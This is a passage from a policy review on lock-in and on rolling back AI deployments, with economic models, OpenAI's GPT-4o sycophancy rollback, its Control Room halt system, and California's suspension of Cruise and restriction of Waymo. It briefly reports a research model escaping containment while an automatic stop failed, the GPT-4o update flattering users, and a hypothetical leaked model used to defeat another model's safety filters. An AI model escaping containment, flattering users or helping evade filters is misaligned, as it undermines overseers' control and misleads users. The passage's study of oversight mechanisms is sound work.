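Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics is especially prone to path dependence. He gives four reasons: political action depends on what many other people do, formal institutions resist change, those in power can use their authority to gain more of it, and it is often unclear what a policy has achieved. Suppose a legislature authorises automated welfare decisions. Repeal needs a new majority, and the department running the system has gained a budget and staff it can use to defend the system. If critics blame the software for a rise in refusals, the department will answer that the applicants have changed.

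Pierson defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. He distinguishes this from the looser idea that history matters, because an early step can also provoke a reaction against it. For example, a scandal over wrongful refusals might make automation easier to end.

Coate and Morris (1995) argue in *Policy Persistence* that the usual explanation for lasting policies, that beneficiaries lobby to keep them, is seriously incomplete. If farmers are well enough organised to keep a subsidy, they were presumably well enough organised to obtain it, so introducing it made no difference to whether they have it now. A full explanation has to identify something that the policy itself changed.

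One answer, which Coate and Morris attribute to Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991), is that voters learn whether a policy benefits them once it is in place. Suppose a reform would leave 60 voters better off by 3 each and 40 worse off by 3 each. Forty of the winners know in advance that they will gain. The other 60 voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose 1 on average, and they defeat the reform by 60 to 40. If the government introduces it anyway, all 60 winners discover that they have gained and vote to keep it, 60 to 40.

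A pilot can have the same effect, because it shows people whether they gain. That helps a good system survive, and it should help voters remove a bad one, as long as the people who lose from it find out that they have. Claimants who are wrongly refused may not know that the refusal was wrong. Once the AI system is established, withdrawing it becomes the reform with uncertain results, and people who don't know how they would fare under its replacement have a reason to vote to keep it.

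Coate and Morris argue that policies persist because they change what companies have invested in. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from ordinary software. It could earn 14 from an AI service with a permit, or 6 from a restricted version without one. Switching between the two businesses costs 3 in either direction, and the permitted service costs the public 9 a year. Each year, a politician grants the permit only if the company's political contribution exceeds the net loss to society, counting the company's profits.

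| Company's position at the start of year two | Most it would pay for a permit | Society's loss if the politician grants it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still selling ordinary software | 1 | 8 | No permit |
| Already running the AI service | 7 | 2 | Permit |

The company will pay 6 more in the second row than in the first, twice the cost of moving, because it has already paid to enter the AI business and would have to pay again to leave. A permit in the first year therefore leads to a permit in the second, even though society would be better off without one. If moving cost nothing, the company would offer at most 4 in either row, less than the loss of 5, and the permit would lapse.

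This result depends on the assumption that only the company lobbies. If the public were organised too, it could outbid the company. Where the assumption holds, policies should last longer when companies have sunk more money into them. Revocable permits deter some investment, a drawback discussed in the previous section, but a company that has invested less has less reason to fight the permit's withdrawal.

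Coate and Morris point out that persistence can also stop governments from trying things. A policy might benefit everyone for a year, but politicians will reject it if they correctly expect that they won't be able to end it. A credible end date could therefore persuade a cautious government to run some pilots it would otherwise refuse.

The best evidence that adopting a policy makes it persist comes from close votes. *How long do policy changes matter?* follows more than 800 policies put to close referendums in US states since 1900. Proposals that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed, so a large difference in how many are in force decades later is probably due to the vote. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Data on congressional legislation and on referendums abroad showed similar persistence.

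The estimate does not show which mechanism is at work. Companies may have invested, voters may have learned that they benefited, or legislators may have moved on to other matters. Brooks and Manza, in *Why Do Welfare States Persist?*, consider another possibility, that welfare states survive because the public continues to support them. If a policy lasts for that reason, making it easier to repeal would change little.

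### How AI deployments build up switching costs

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, so far mostly by reasoning rather than by measuring costs. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, considers organisations that use AI agents to write and maintain their software. These organisations may gradually fit their interfaces, stored context, tests, working practices and skills to one model. Schieferdecker calls this software production lock-in. Such an organisation could replace any single program and still depend on one supplier's model to write the replacement.

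A welfare agency would become tied to its AI system in similar ways. Its staff might write instructions to suit one model's quirks, and the system might store years of caseworkers' corrections and use them to assess new claims. Even if the supplier handed over all this material, another model might respond differently to the same instructions, so the agency would have to test the system's decisions again.

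Staff habits can reinforce one another across an organisation or profession. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's argument from products to habits. People who get good enough answers from an AI system have reason to delegate more and check less. When most people do this, shared standards of checking decline, and no one gains much by being the only one to return to careful work. Hila suggests that institutions can counter this by setting norms. The agency might, for example, have caseworkers decide a sample of claims unaided. The argument is theoretical, and experiments that take AI away from its users test it more directly.

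Lock-in can also extend beyond a single organisation. In their literature review *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe how data centres and supply chains, university courses, research priorities and regulation can adapt to the dominant kind of AI. They reserve the term lock-in for cases where an earlier choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable. By this definition, an agency that could rehire its caseworkers at great expense would be path-dependent but not locked in.

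Switching costs can do damage even if no customer tries to leave. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a supplier that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the system. Evidence of harm is more useful to a customer that can credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation. High switching costs weaken that threat, so the customer monitors less closely, the regulator receives less evidence, and the supplier spends less on prevention.

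In the model's worked example, a system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the supplier takes no preventive action. With a high switching cost, 9 on the model's scale, the chance is 37 per cent. Cutting that cost to 1 lowers the chance to 27 per cent. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero, and under the model's equations they would do so even if the switching cost stayed high. The parameters are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the mechanism connects two of the five conditions for a rollback, because an agency without a fallback also has less reason to look for faults.

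### Do AI agents make switching cheap?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will remove many switching costs. Customers typically stay with a bank, payroll provider or business software supplier because leaving means moving records, rebuilding settings, redirecting payments and telling everyone concerned. These tasks have clear tests of success, such as whether the data arrived and the payment went through, so AI agents can match the old data fields to the new ones, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. Where this work was all that kept a customer in place, Catalini and colleagues expect the barrier to disappear.

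If they are right, agents could also make the kind of tested migration that Tran looks for cheap enough to repeat every year.

Catalini and colleagues say several switching costs would remain, including context that a customer cannot export, other parties who refuse to move, and responsibility for mistakes in regulated records. Changing payroll providers becomes mechanically easier, for example, but the old provider still has an advantage in tax filings, financial controls and correcting errors. They also expect platforms to resist by blocking agents that act for users. The table adds lost skills and political opposition, two costs that matter when withdrawing a system.

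| Cost of leaving | What AI agents can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data and rebuilding connections | Most of the work | Getting access, if the supplier blocks agents |
| Accumulated context and memory | Transfer whatever the supplier exports | Rebuilding what the supplier keeps |
| Checking the new system | Routine tests and parallel runs | Expert judgement and liability for errors |
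| Other organisations that rely on the old system | Translate between old and new formats | Getting those organisations to agree |
| Lost staff skills | Help with training | Recruitment and practice |
| Political opposition | Very little | Companies and users with something to lose |

How much agents help depends on which of these costs is largest. If moving data and rebuilding connections account for 60 per cent of the cost of replacing the welfare agency's system, and agents eliminate nine-tenths of that work, the total cost falls by 54 per cent. Even perfect migration agents could save only another 6 per cent of the original cost, because the other 40 per cent goes on things like checking and retraining.

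Agents may also be poor judges of the new system if they share the old one's faults. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built on the same model or data as the system it checks will inherit its failures. If the agency is replacing its software because it wrongly refuses claimants, it needs people or a differently built model to check whether the new system does too.

The two sides of this dispute are partly discussing different ways of leaving an AI system. Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest for an agency replacing one AI system with another. It is much weaker for one returning to human decisions, because moving the records does not bring back experienced caseworkers. Like Ide, Catalini and colleagues expect automating entry-level work to make expertise scarcer. AI could therefore make it easier to change suppliers but harder to stop using AI altogether. A contract that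 guarantees data export would help an agency change suppliers but do little to help it return to human decisions.

### Persistence and the cost of reversal

Many studies of persistence start with something that lasted and try to explain why. Coate and Morris begin with American farm programmes that continued long after the farmers had become far richer than the taxpayers supporting them, and with "temporary" ethnic preferences that outlived their time limits. Such cases can show how a choice became entrenched, but not how often that happens, because they leave out the policies and products that people dropped without difficulty. David acknowledged that his keyboard story could not establish how much of the world works the same way. The referendum study avoids this problem by following rejected proposals as well as successful ones, but it covers laws, not technologies.

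A complete record of which choices lasted would still not show how much it would have cost to reverse them. An agency may keep a system because leaving would cost 100 and bring a benefit of 50, or because leaving would cost 1 and bring no benefit. In both cases, an outside observer sees only that the agency kept the system. The referendum study records whether a policy was in force, but not how hard it would have been to repeal. On AI, Schieferdecker lists sources of switching costs without estimating their size, and Catalini and colleagues predict from theory that many of these costs will fall.

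The 1956 typing test, which needed only 20 typists, is a rare case of checking whether a change was worthwhile before deciding on it. A welfare agency could run a similar test by having a few caseworkers assess a month's claims without the software and recording how long they took and how many decisions they got wrong.

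## Engineering and incident records: what can be technically rolled back

Part of the difficulty of leaving an AI system is technical, and engineers can often measure it by timing how long the system takes to stop and listing what they have to repair afterwards. The stopping time and the repairs depend mainly on where the software runs and who controls the computers.

### Four forms of deployment

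| Form of deployment | Who can stop it | How fast | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its provider | The provider for everyone, or a customer for itself | Seconds to about a day | Past outputs, saved memory and software that relies on the model |
| Installed on a customer's machines | The customer, or the provider if it kept a remote control | Minutes at one site, weeks or more across many customers | Installed copies, backups and past outputs |
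| Built into vehicles or devices | Whoever controls the updates, or an owner who switches the device off | Minutes for a connected fleet, much longer if owners have to act | The hardware, and any device that missed the update |
| Openly downloadable weights | Each person who holds a copy, for that copy only | Never complete | Every copy and every modified version |

The times for hosted models come from OpenAI's records. The others are rough, since they depend on how quickly customers and owners act.

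When a provider hosts a model, customers send requests to the provider's servers over the internet, so the provider can restrict, replace or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Customers can stop sending requests, but they can't keep a version that the provider wants to retire. Many ChatGPT users were unhappy to discover this when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model.

A hospital or bank may install a model on its own machines so that confidential records never leave the building. It can then switch the model off without asking anyone. But the supplier may know little about how the model behaves there, and if it discovers a fault, it can only publish a correction and urge customers to install it. Some suppliers keep more control by issuing a licence key that stops working unless they renew it, which acts as a sunset clause. A hospital has good reason to refuse such a key, because its system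 would stop if the supplier went bankrupt.

Manufacturers can update vehicles and devices remotely, and Waymo has carried out a software recall by updating the robotaxis it operates. The software in a moving car has to bring the car to a safe halt before shutting down, and someone may then have to collect the car. An update cannot repair a faulty sensor. Some manufacturers program their devices to reject older software so that attackers can't reinstall a version with known security holes. To restore the old software on these devices, the manufacturer has to reissue it as a new version.

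### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A developer that has published weights can delete the download page and ask other websites to do the same, which will deter casual users. But it cannot take back copies that people already have, and those people can modify the model or post it again elsewhere.

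O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, exclude open models from their proposals for this reason, calling limits on them "largely unenforceable". They regard theft of a hosted model's weights as irreversible too. In one of their hypothetical incidents, someone leaks a company's model, and people use it to devise prompts that defeat the safety filters on another company's more capable model. The second company has to withdraw its product. An irreversible release may therefore weaken the safeguards on models that their developers still control.

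In Gans's model, deploying a system everywhere when the chance of harm is one in five is worth 0.92 if the planner can withdraw it and 0.38 if the planner cannot. When the chance is one in three, the values are 0.27 and −0.63. If the system cannot be withdrawn and the chance of harm is one in five, partial deployment is the best choice in the model, but a developer that publishes weights does not control how many people use them.

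A developer can host a model first and publish the weights only after a period of use has revealed no serious harm. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing smaller versions over several months before the largest one. Hosting a model first helps only with harms that appear during the hosted period.

Open weights can make a deployment easier for an individual user to reverse. A welfare agency that has saved a copy of the model can return to exactly that version years later, and no supplier can retire it. The agency can also stop using it whenever it likes. But the developer and the public lose the power to withdraw the model.

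### Restrictions short of shutdown

A provider that keeps control of a model has many options between leaving it alone and switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted these options into five groups.

| What the provider restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block people who misuse the model, or admit only an approved list |
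| Frequency of use | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs, or reduce how much text the model can take into account |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software |
| All operation (shutdown) | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to its servers or delete it |

The provider can combine these measures. Suppose it discovers that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it call an emergency meeting, keep the model running for approved customers with safety-critical services, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

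They adapted their procedure from the way cybersecurity teams respond to attacks:

1. **Preparation.** The provider identifies threats, decides what will trigger a restriction and names the people who can order one. It agrees fallbacks with customers and writes its right to restrict the model into their contracts.
2. **Monitoring.** Staff keep testing the model after launch, watch its inputs and outputs, and collect reports from users and journalists. They pass serious cases to someone with authority.
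3. **Execution.** The provider applies the restriction, alerts customers and the relevant government agencies, and starts the fallbacks.
4. **Recovery.** The provider repairs and tests the model, restores service and reviews what went wrong.

Some restrictions should take effect automatically, because a person would be too slow to stop a model from printing instructions for a weapon. People also need the power to act when no automatic trigger has fired. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on a production line can pull to stop the line.

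O'Brien and colleagues prefer targeted restrictions partly because shutting down a model may break customers' software or, in some industries, lead to deaths. They also worry that companies will be less willing to act once customers have built on a model, which is Collingridge's dilemma developing over months. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products could depend on them.

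*Deployment corrections*, an early proposal, tested its procedure only on imaginary incidents. AI companies have since adopted arrangements that resemble parts of it, though not necessarily because of it. Twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers how the company detects, investigates and externally reports critical safety incidents. Monitoring software, employees or users can flag an incident, and a response team then assesses the cause and contains the problem, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI also uses approved lists, offering some of its stronger cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to vetted experts, according to 日本時事新聞's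 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Standards for resuming after a pause are less developed. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature search that found no solid framework for deciding when a company may resume. The closest proposal sets a stricter standard for resuming than for stopping but does not define which safeguards would be adequate. According to the post, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model that had got around its containment, then restored access weeks later. Without a standard set in advance, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company resumed because it had fixed the fault or because the pause had become expensive.

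### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a widely used AI model took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the rollback. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,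 which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI spent well over half of that time releasing the update and finding out that it was bad. Better testing could have prevented the episode, whereas faster rollback software would have shortened it by a day at most.

In OpenAI's tests before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

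The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because people tend to enjoy flattery. The same preference may have helped cause it. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

The company promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to invite volunteers to try some updates early. The second promise matters most for reversibility, because the expert testers had noticed something wrong but could not stop the release.

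This rollback was easier because OpenAI hosted the model, still had the previous version, and was dealing with a fault that users could see and complain about. If an update to a welfare agency's model had wrongly refused one claimant in a hundred, a weekend of user feedback would probably not have revealed it. Even here, restoring the old model could not reverse decisions that people had made on the new one's advice.

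### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI can stop a model much faster inside its own research systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. During research, the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring, backed by a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

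凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. Each research job has an identification number, and the servers that run the models check whether the job still has permission before answering its next request. The monitoring system or a member of staff can stop a job by cancelling its permission. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking at every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. 日本時事新聞 notes that the halt works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program did not include a stop function.

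The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's internal jobs, such as training, testing and data processing, not to withdrawing ChatGPT. The company runs its public services on a separate, more centralised system that it can already take offline, according to 凤凰网. Halting a research job is also simpler than the GPT-4o rollback, because it doesn't require deploying a replacement model.

The figure leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an alert went off within 15 minutes of a research model's breach, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a working 35-second halt, the run would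 have ended in under 19 minutes, with up to 18 of them taken up by detection and acknowledgement.

This kind of monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's system for its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the jobs it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A false alarm in research wastes computing time, but in a welfare agency the same rule could stop payments whenever the control system crashed. The agency would need caseworkers or simpler software ready to take over before it could safely copy OpenAI's design.

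### Why the old version may not restore the old service

OpenAI went back to a version it had replaced only days earlier. A version from last year may no longer work, because the rest of the service, including its data, instructions, connected software and computers, changes over time.

Data formats are a common obstacle to rollback. Suppose the welfare agency's old model read one record per household and the new one reads a separate record for each person. After six months, the agency has thousands of claims that the old model cannot read. Engineers could merge each household's records, but they would lose some information that doesn't fit the old format. They can avoid this by saving data in both formats until they are sure they won't need the old model, though this takes more storage and the two sets may disagree.

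A fault can survive a rollback in stored memory. If the new model has written summaries of claimants' cases, the old model will read them after the rollback and may repeat their mistakes. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. To undo a faulty update fully, engineers need to know which model version wrote each memory so that they can check or delete the suspect ones.

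Other software also comes to depend on the new model. The agency's payment program may rely on a risk score that only the new model produces, and the fraud team may have built its own tool around the same score. Engineers then have to change both of those programs as well to roll back the model. These dependencies are software examples of what Bergen calls micro-irreversibilities.

A provider may also have reassigned or sold the specialised chips that ran the old model. Engineers can often adapt a model to other chips, but they have to test it again because its speed and answers may change.

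Even a perfectly preserved version can give worse results than it used to. NIST uses the term "drift" for shifts in a deployed system's performance as conditions change. If the legislature raised the income limit for a benefit in April, a model restored from January would apply the old limit. The earlier version may also share the fault that prompted the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest withdrawing previous versions as well when a provider doesn't know whether going back would help.

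### Design choices that preserve rollback

The simplest precaution is to keep the previous version, along with its instructions, settings and data formats. Storing the files costs little, but keeping the version ready to use costs much more. If a service needs 100 servers, an operator that reserves 10 more for the old model can move a tenth of its users back at once and the rest as it reassigns machines. The operator also has to keep fixing security holes in both versions. The GPT-4o case is good evidence that an operator can return to a retained version within days of an update, but it does not show how long an old version stays usable.

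A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad version reaches. Engineers send a small share of requests to the new version, compare the results with those from the old one, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. If OpenAI had held its April update at 5 per cent of users over the weekend, it would have exposed about 25 million weekly users instead of as many as 500 million. However, most users wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes, and the operator pays to run two versions.

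The size of the first group matters when faults are rare. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 39 per cent chance of including it, and a trial of 50,000 has a 99 per cent chance. But a larger trial would not have prevented OpenAI's flattery problem, because test users saw the flattery and liked it. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer. The request is evidence of government demand for gradual rollouts, but not of how many faults they catch.

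Fallbacks need rehearsal as well as funding. NIST suggests giving risk teams the resources to consider manual or partly automated alternatives. Its reading list includes Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random so that engineers learn whether the service keeps running. An emergency mechanism may not work when someone needs it, as happened when an automatic stop failed at OpenAI in September. A welfare agency could process claims without its software for one day every quarter. It would lose about 1.6 per cent of its automated working days (4 out of 250) and learn how many claims its staff could still handle. For some tasks no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues say it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the start in cases such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

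An organisation can also design its software to work with more than one supplier's model. It then has to test every important change on each model and do without features that only one supplier offers. If two suppliers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being unavailable on a given day, both would be unavailable on only one day in 10,000. This calculation no longer holds if the models share a weakness. In the imaginary incident with the leaked model, companies and regulators have to discuss whether to withdraw other models, because the same attack might work on them.

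Among these precautions, interchangeable suppliers have the weakest supporting evidence. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI agents will make switching suppliers cheap, but OpenAI's rollback did not test this because the company returned to one of its own models. An agency could run its own test by sending a sample of old claims, with personal details removed, to a second supplier's model. Caseworkers would then check every decision on which the two models disagree and some on which they agree.

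## Permit records: Cruise and Waymo in California

A company can stop its connected robotaxi fleet within minutes, but it may prefer to keep the fleet running. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can overrule that decision, and it has done so with two companies. In October 2023 it suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue operating everywhere else.

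### Two permits and little local control

The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use California's public roads. A company applying for a deployment permit must specify where and in what conditions its cars are designed to drive (their operational design domain). The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the company must get the DMV's approval again before expanding into new areas.

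The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the requirements, which include insurance and a passenger safety plan that covers, for example, hostile strangers and access for disabled riders. The company must also hold a DMV deployment permit, so a DMV suspension also stops its paid driverless rides.

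The CPUC reviews a company most strictly when it first applies. In August 2023, the commission itself approved Waymo's first application. Staff review later changes to the safety plan, checking only whether it meets the commission's existing rules. They approved expansions in March 2024, May 2025 and August 2026, and the service grew from San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county to large areas of northern and southern California.

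Cities have little say in these permit decisions. When Waymo sought its latest expansion, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars might block trolley tracks and said local governments should have a voice. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control belonged in the commission's rulemaking. They approved the expansion even though several Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones about three months earlier, since judging the cars' driving was outside their role.

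San Francisco had run into the same problem earlier. In January 2023 its county transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for a citywide commercial service, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The commission approved both Waymo and Cruise on 10 August. The city asked it to reconsider and to pause the expansion, but the commission had not acted on either request by late October, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). The commission later modified its Waymo resolution, but the approval stood. San Francisco could detect the disruption, one of the five conditions for a rollback, but had no authority to act.

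The city's weakness showed again during a power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold, and the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. These details come from the California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the new regulations, companies have to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Cities can therefore restrict robotaxis, but only during an emergency.

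### Cruise: half the fleet, then all of it

The August 2023 vote allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had obstructed emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal sanctions were suspension and revocation. It thought these too drastic and instead got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

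A smaller fleet has fewer accidents, but each remaining car is as likely as before to handle one badly. At about 9.30 pm on 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol on 3 October and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, without telling them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account at the time, saying that it had shown the department the full video.

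On 24 October the DMV suspended two permits with immediate effect, one for commercial deployment and one for driverless testing.

| Permit | Legal ground | The DMV's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The cars are not safe for public operation | The car tried to pull over with a person beneath it |
| Deployment | The company misrepresented safety information | Cruise did not disclose the manoeuvre |
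| Driverless testing | Public safety requires immediate suspension | Test cars might react in the same way |
| Driverless testing | An act or omission makes testing an unreasonable risk | The omission hindered the DMV's assessment of the cars |

The company's conduct, as well as the car's, therefore counted against it. A regulator that relies on a company's own footage cannot judge any of that company's cars if the footage is incomplete. The omission also delayed the DMV, which acted 22 days after the collision but only 11 days after it received the full video. It could perhaps have acted ten days sooner if it had known everything on 3 October.

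Both orders were suspensions and came with a form for requesting reinstatement, although the Assembly's paper describes Cruise's DMV permit as revoked. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so it could still develop a fix on California's roads.

Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. Uber, by contrast, kept operating in London while it appealed against losing its licence. The ordinary federal notice procedure would have left Cruise's cars on the road longer. The drawback of acting this quickly is that a wrongly suspended company loses its revenue before anyone hears its case.

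To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. The suspension had no set time limit, and Cruise had to meet the requirements to the department's satisfaction (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps, but neither the orders nor the statement included a measurable standard, such as a number of simulated collisions after which the car must stay still, so outsiders could not tell how close Cruise was to returning.

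Companies can return to the road after such a sanction. The DMV withdrew a permit from Pony.ai, another developer, after one of its cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Pony.ai corrected the faulty code and recalled three vehicles, and by late 2022 the DMV had allowed it to drive again, but only with a safety driver. The DMV later suspended the company again over its test drivers and reinstated it, after which Pony.ai moved its operations out of California.

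Cruise never regained its driverless permits. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case, all because of its incomplete accounts of the collision. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The three penalties came to about 0.02 per cent of that sum, so they were trivial compared with what the company stood to lose without its permits.

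The suspension probably hastened the closure, but General Motors gave other reasons, including growing competition and the cost of expanding. It still uses some of Cruise's technology in driver-assistance systems. A suspension is meant to be reversible, but a company without revenue may close before it can satisfy the regulator, so a long suspension can have much the same effect as a revocation.

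### The 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that give it more choices before and after launch. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Each stage requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV had previously barred autonomous heavy vehicles from public roads, and they can now complete most of their test miles outside California.

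These distances can expose common faults but may miss rare ones. If a fault appears on average once in a million miles, the chance of finding it is about 10 per cent in a light vehicle's 100,000 miles of testing and about 63 per cent in a heavy vehicle's million miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than the rules require, and its cars still drove into freeway construction zones in 2026.

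A company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. A good safety case can cover dangers that rarely arise in testing, such as a person trapped under the car. But the company writes it, so the DMV needs enough expertise to find what is missing.

After launch, companies must report their total mileage, their system failures and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV previously learned of stuck cars from social media and the news. Companies with commercial permits must now also report crashes to the DMV in the federal format, and must keep doing so even if the federal government stops requiring crash reports.

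Police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly's paper identifies as weaknesses that the notice carries no specified penalty and that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. If a company failed to pass on a notice, the DMV might never hear of the violation. Cruise's incomplete video shows why a regulator should not rely on the company alone for this information.

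The most important change for reversibility is that the DMV can now impose targeted restrictions. It can cut the number of vehicles in an area, shorten operating hours, require a safety driver, or bar a fleet from certain roads or weather conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. Under the new rules, the DMV could have ordered Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023 instead of needing the company's agreement.

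Halving a fleet halves the public's exposure to every fault, whereas keeping it off certain roads removes nearly all exposure to faults that occur only there but does not reduce exposure to other faults. Regulators therefore have to know what kind of fault they face before they can choose the right restriction.

In August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued for the repeal of the regulations on testing heavy driverless trucks, arguing that the DMV had not properly studied the consequences (Teamsters, 2026).

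### Waymo: back to the freeway and off again

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past signs closing ramps and entered construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had improved how the cars responded to closures, according to the recall report filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026).

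On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones closing off freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company reported that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. One passenger said the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it (SFist, 2026).

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) describes the restriction as Waymo's own response. The DMV later referred to a "prior restriction" after the May incidents but did not say who had imposed it. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and the vehicles continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

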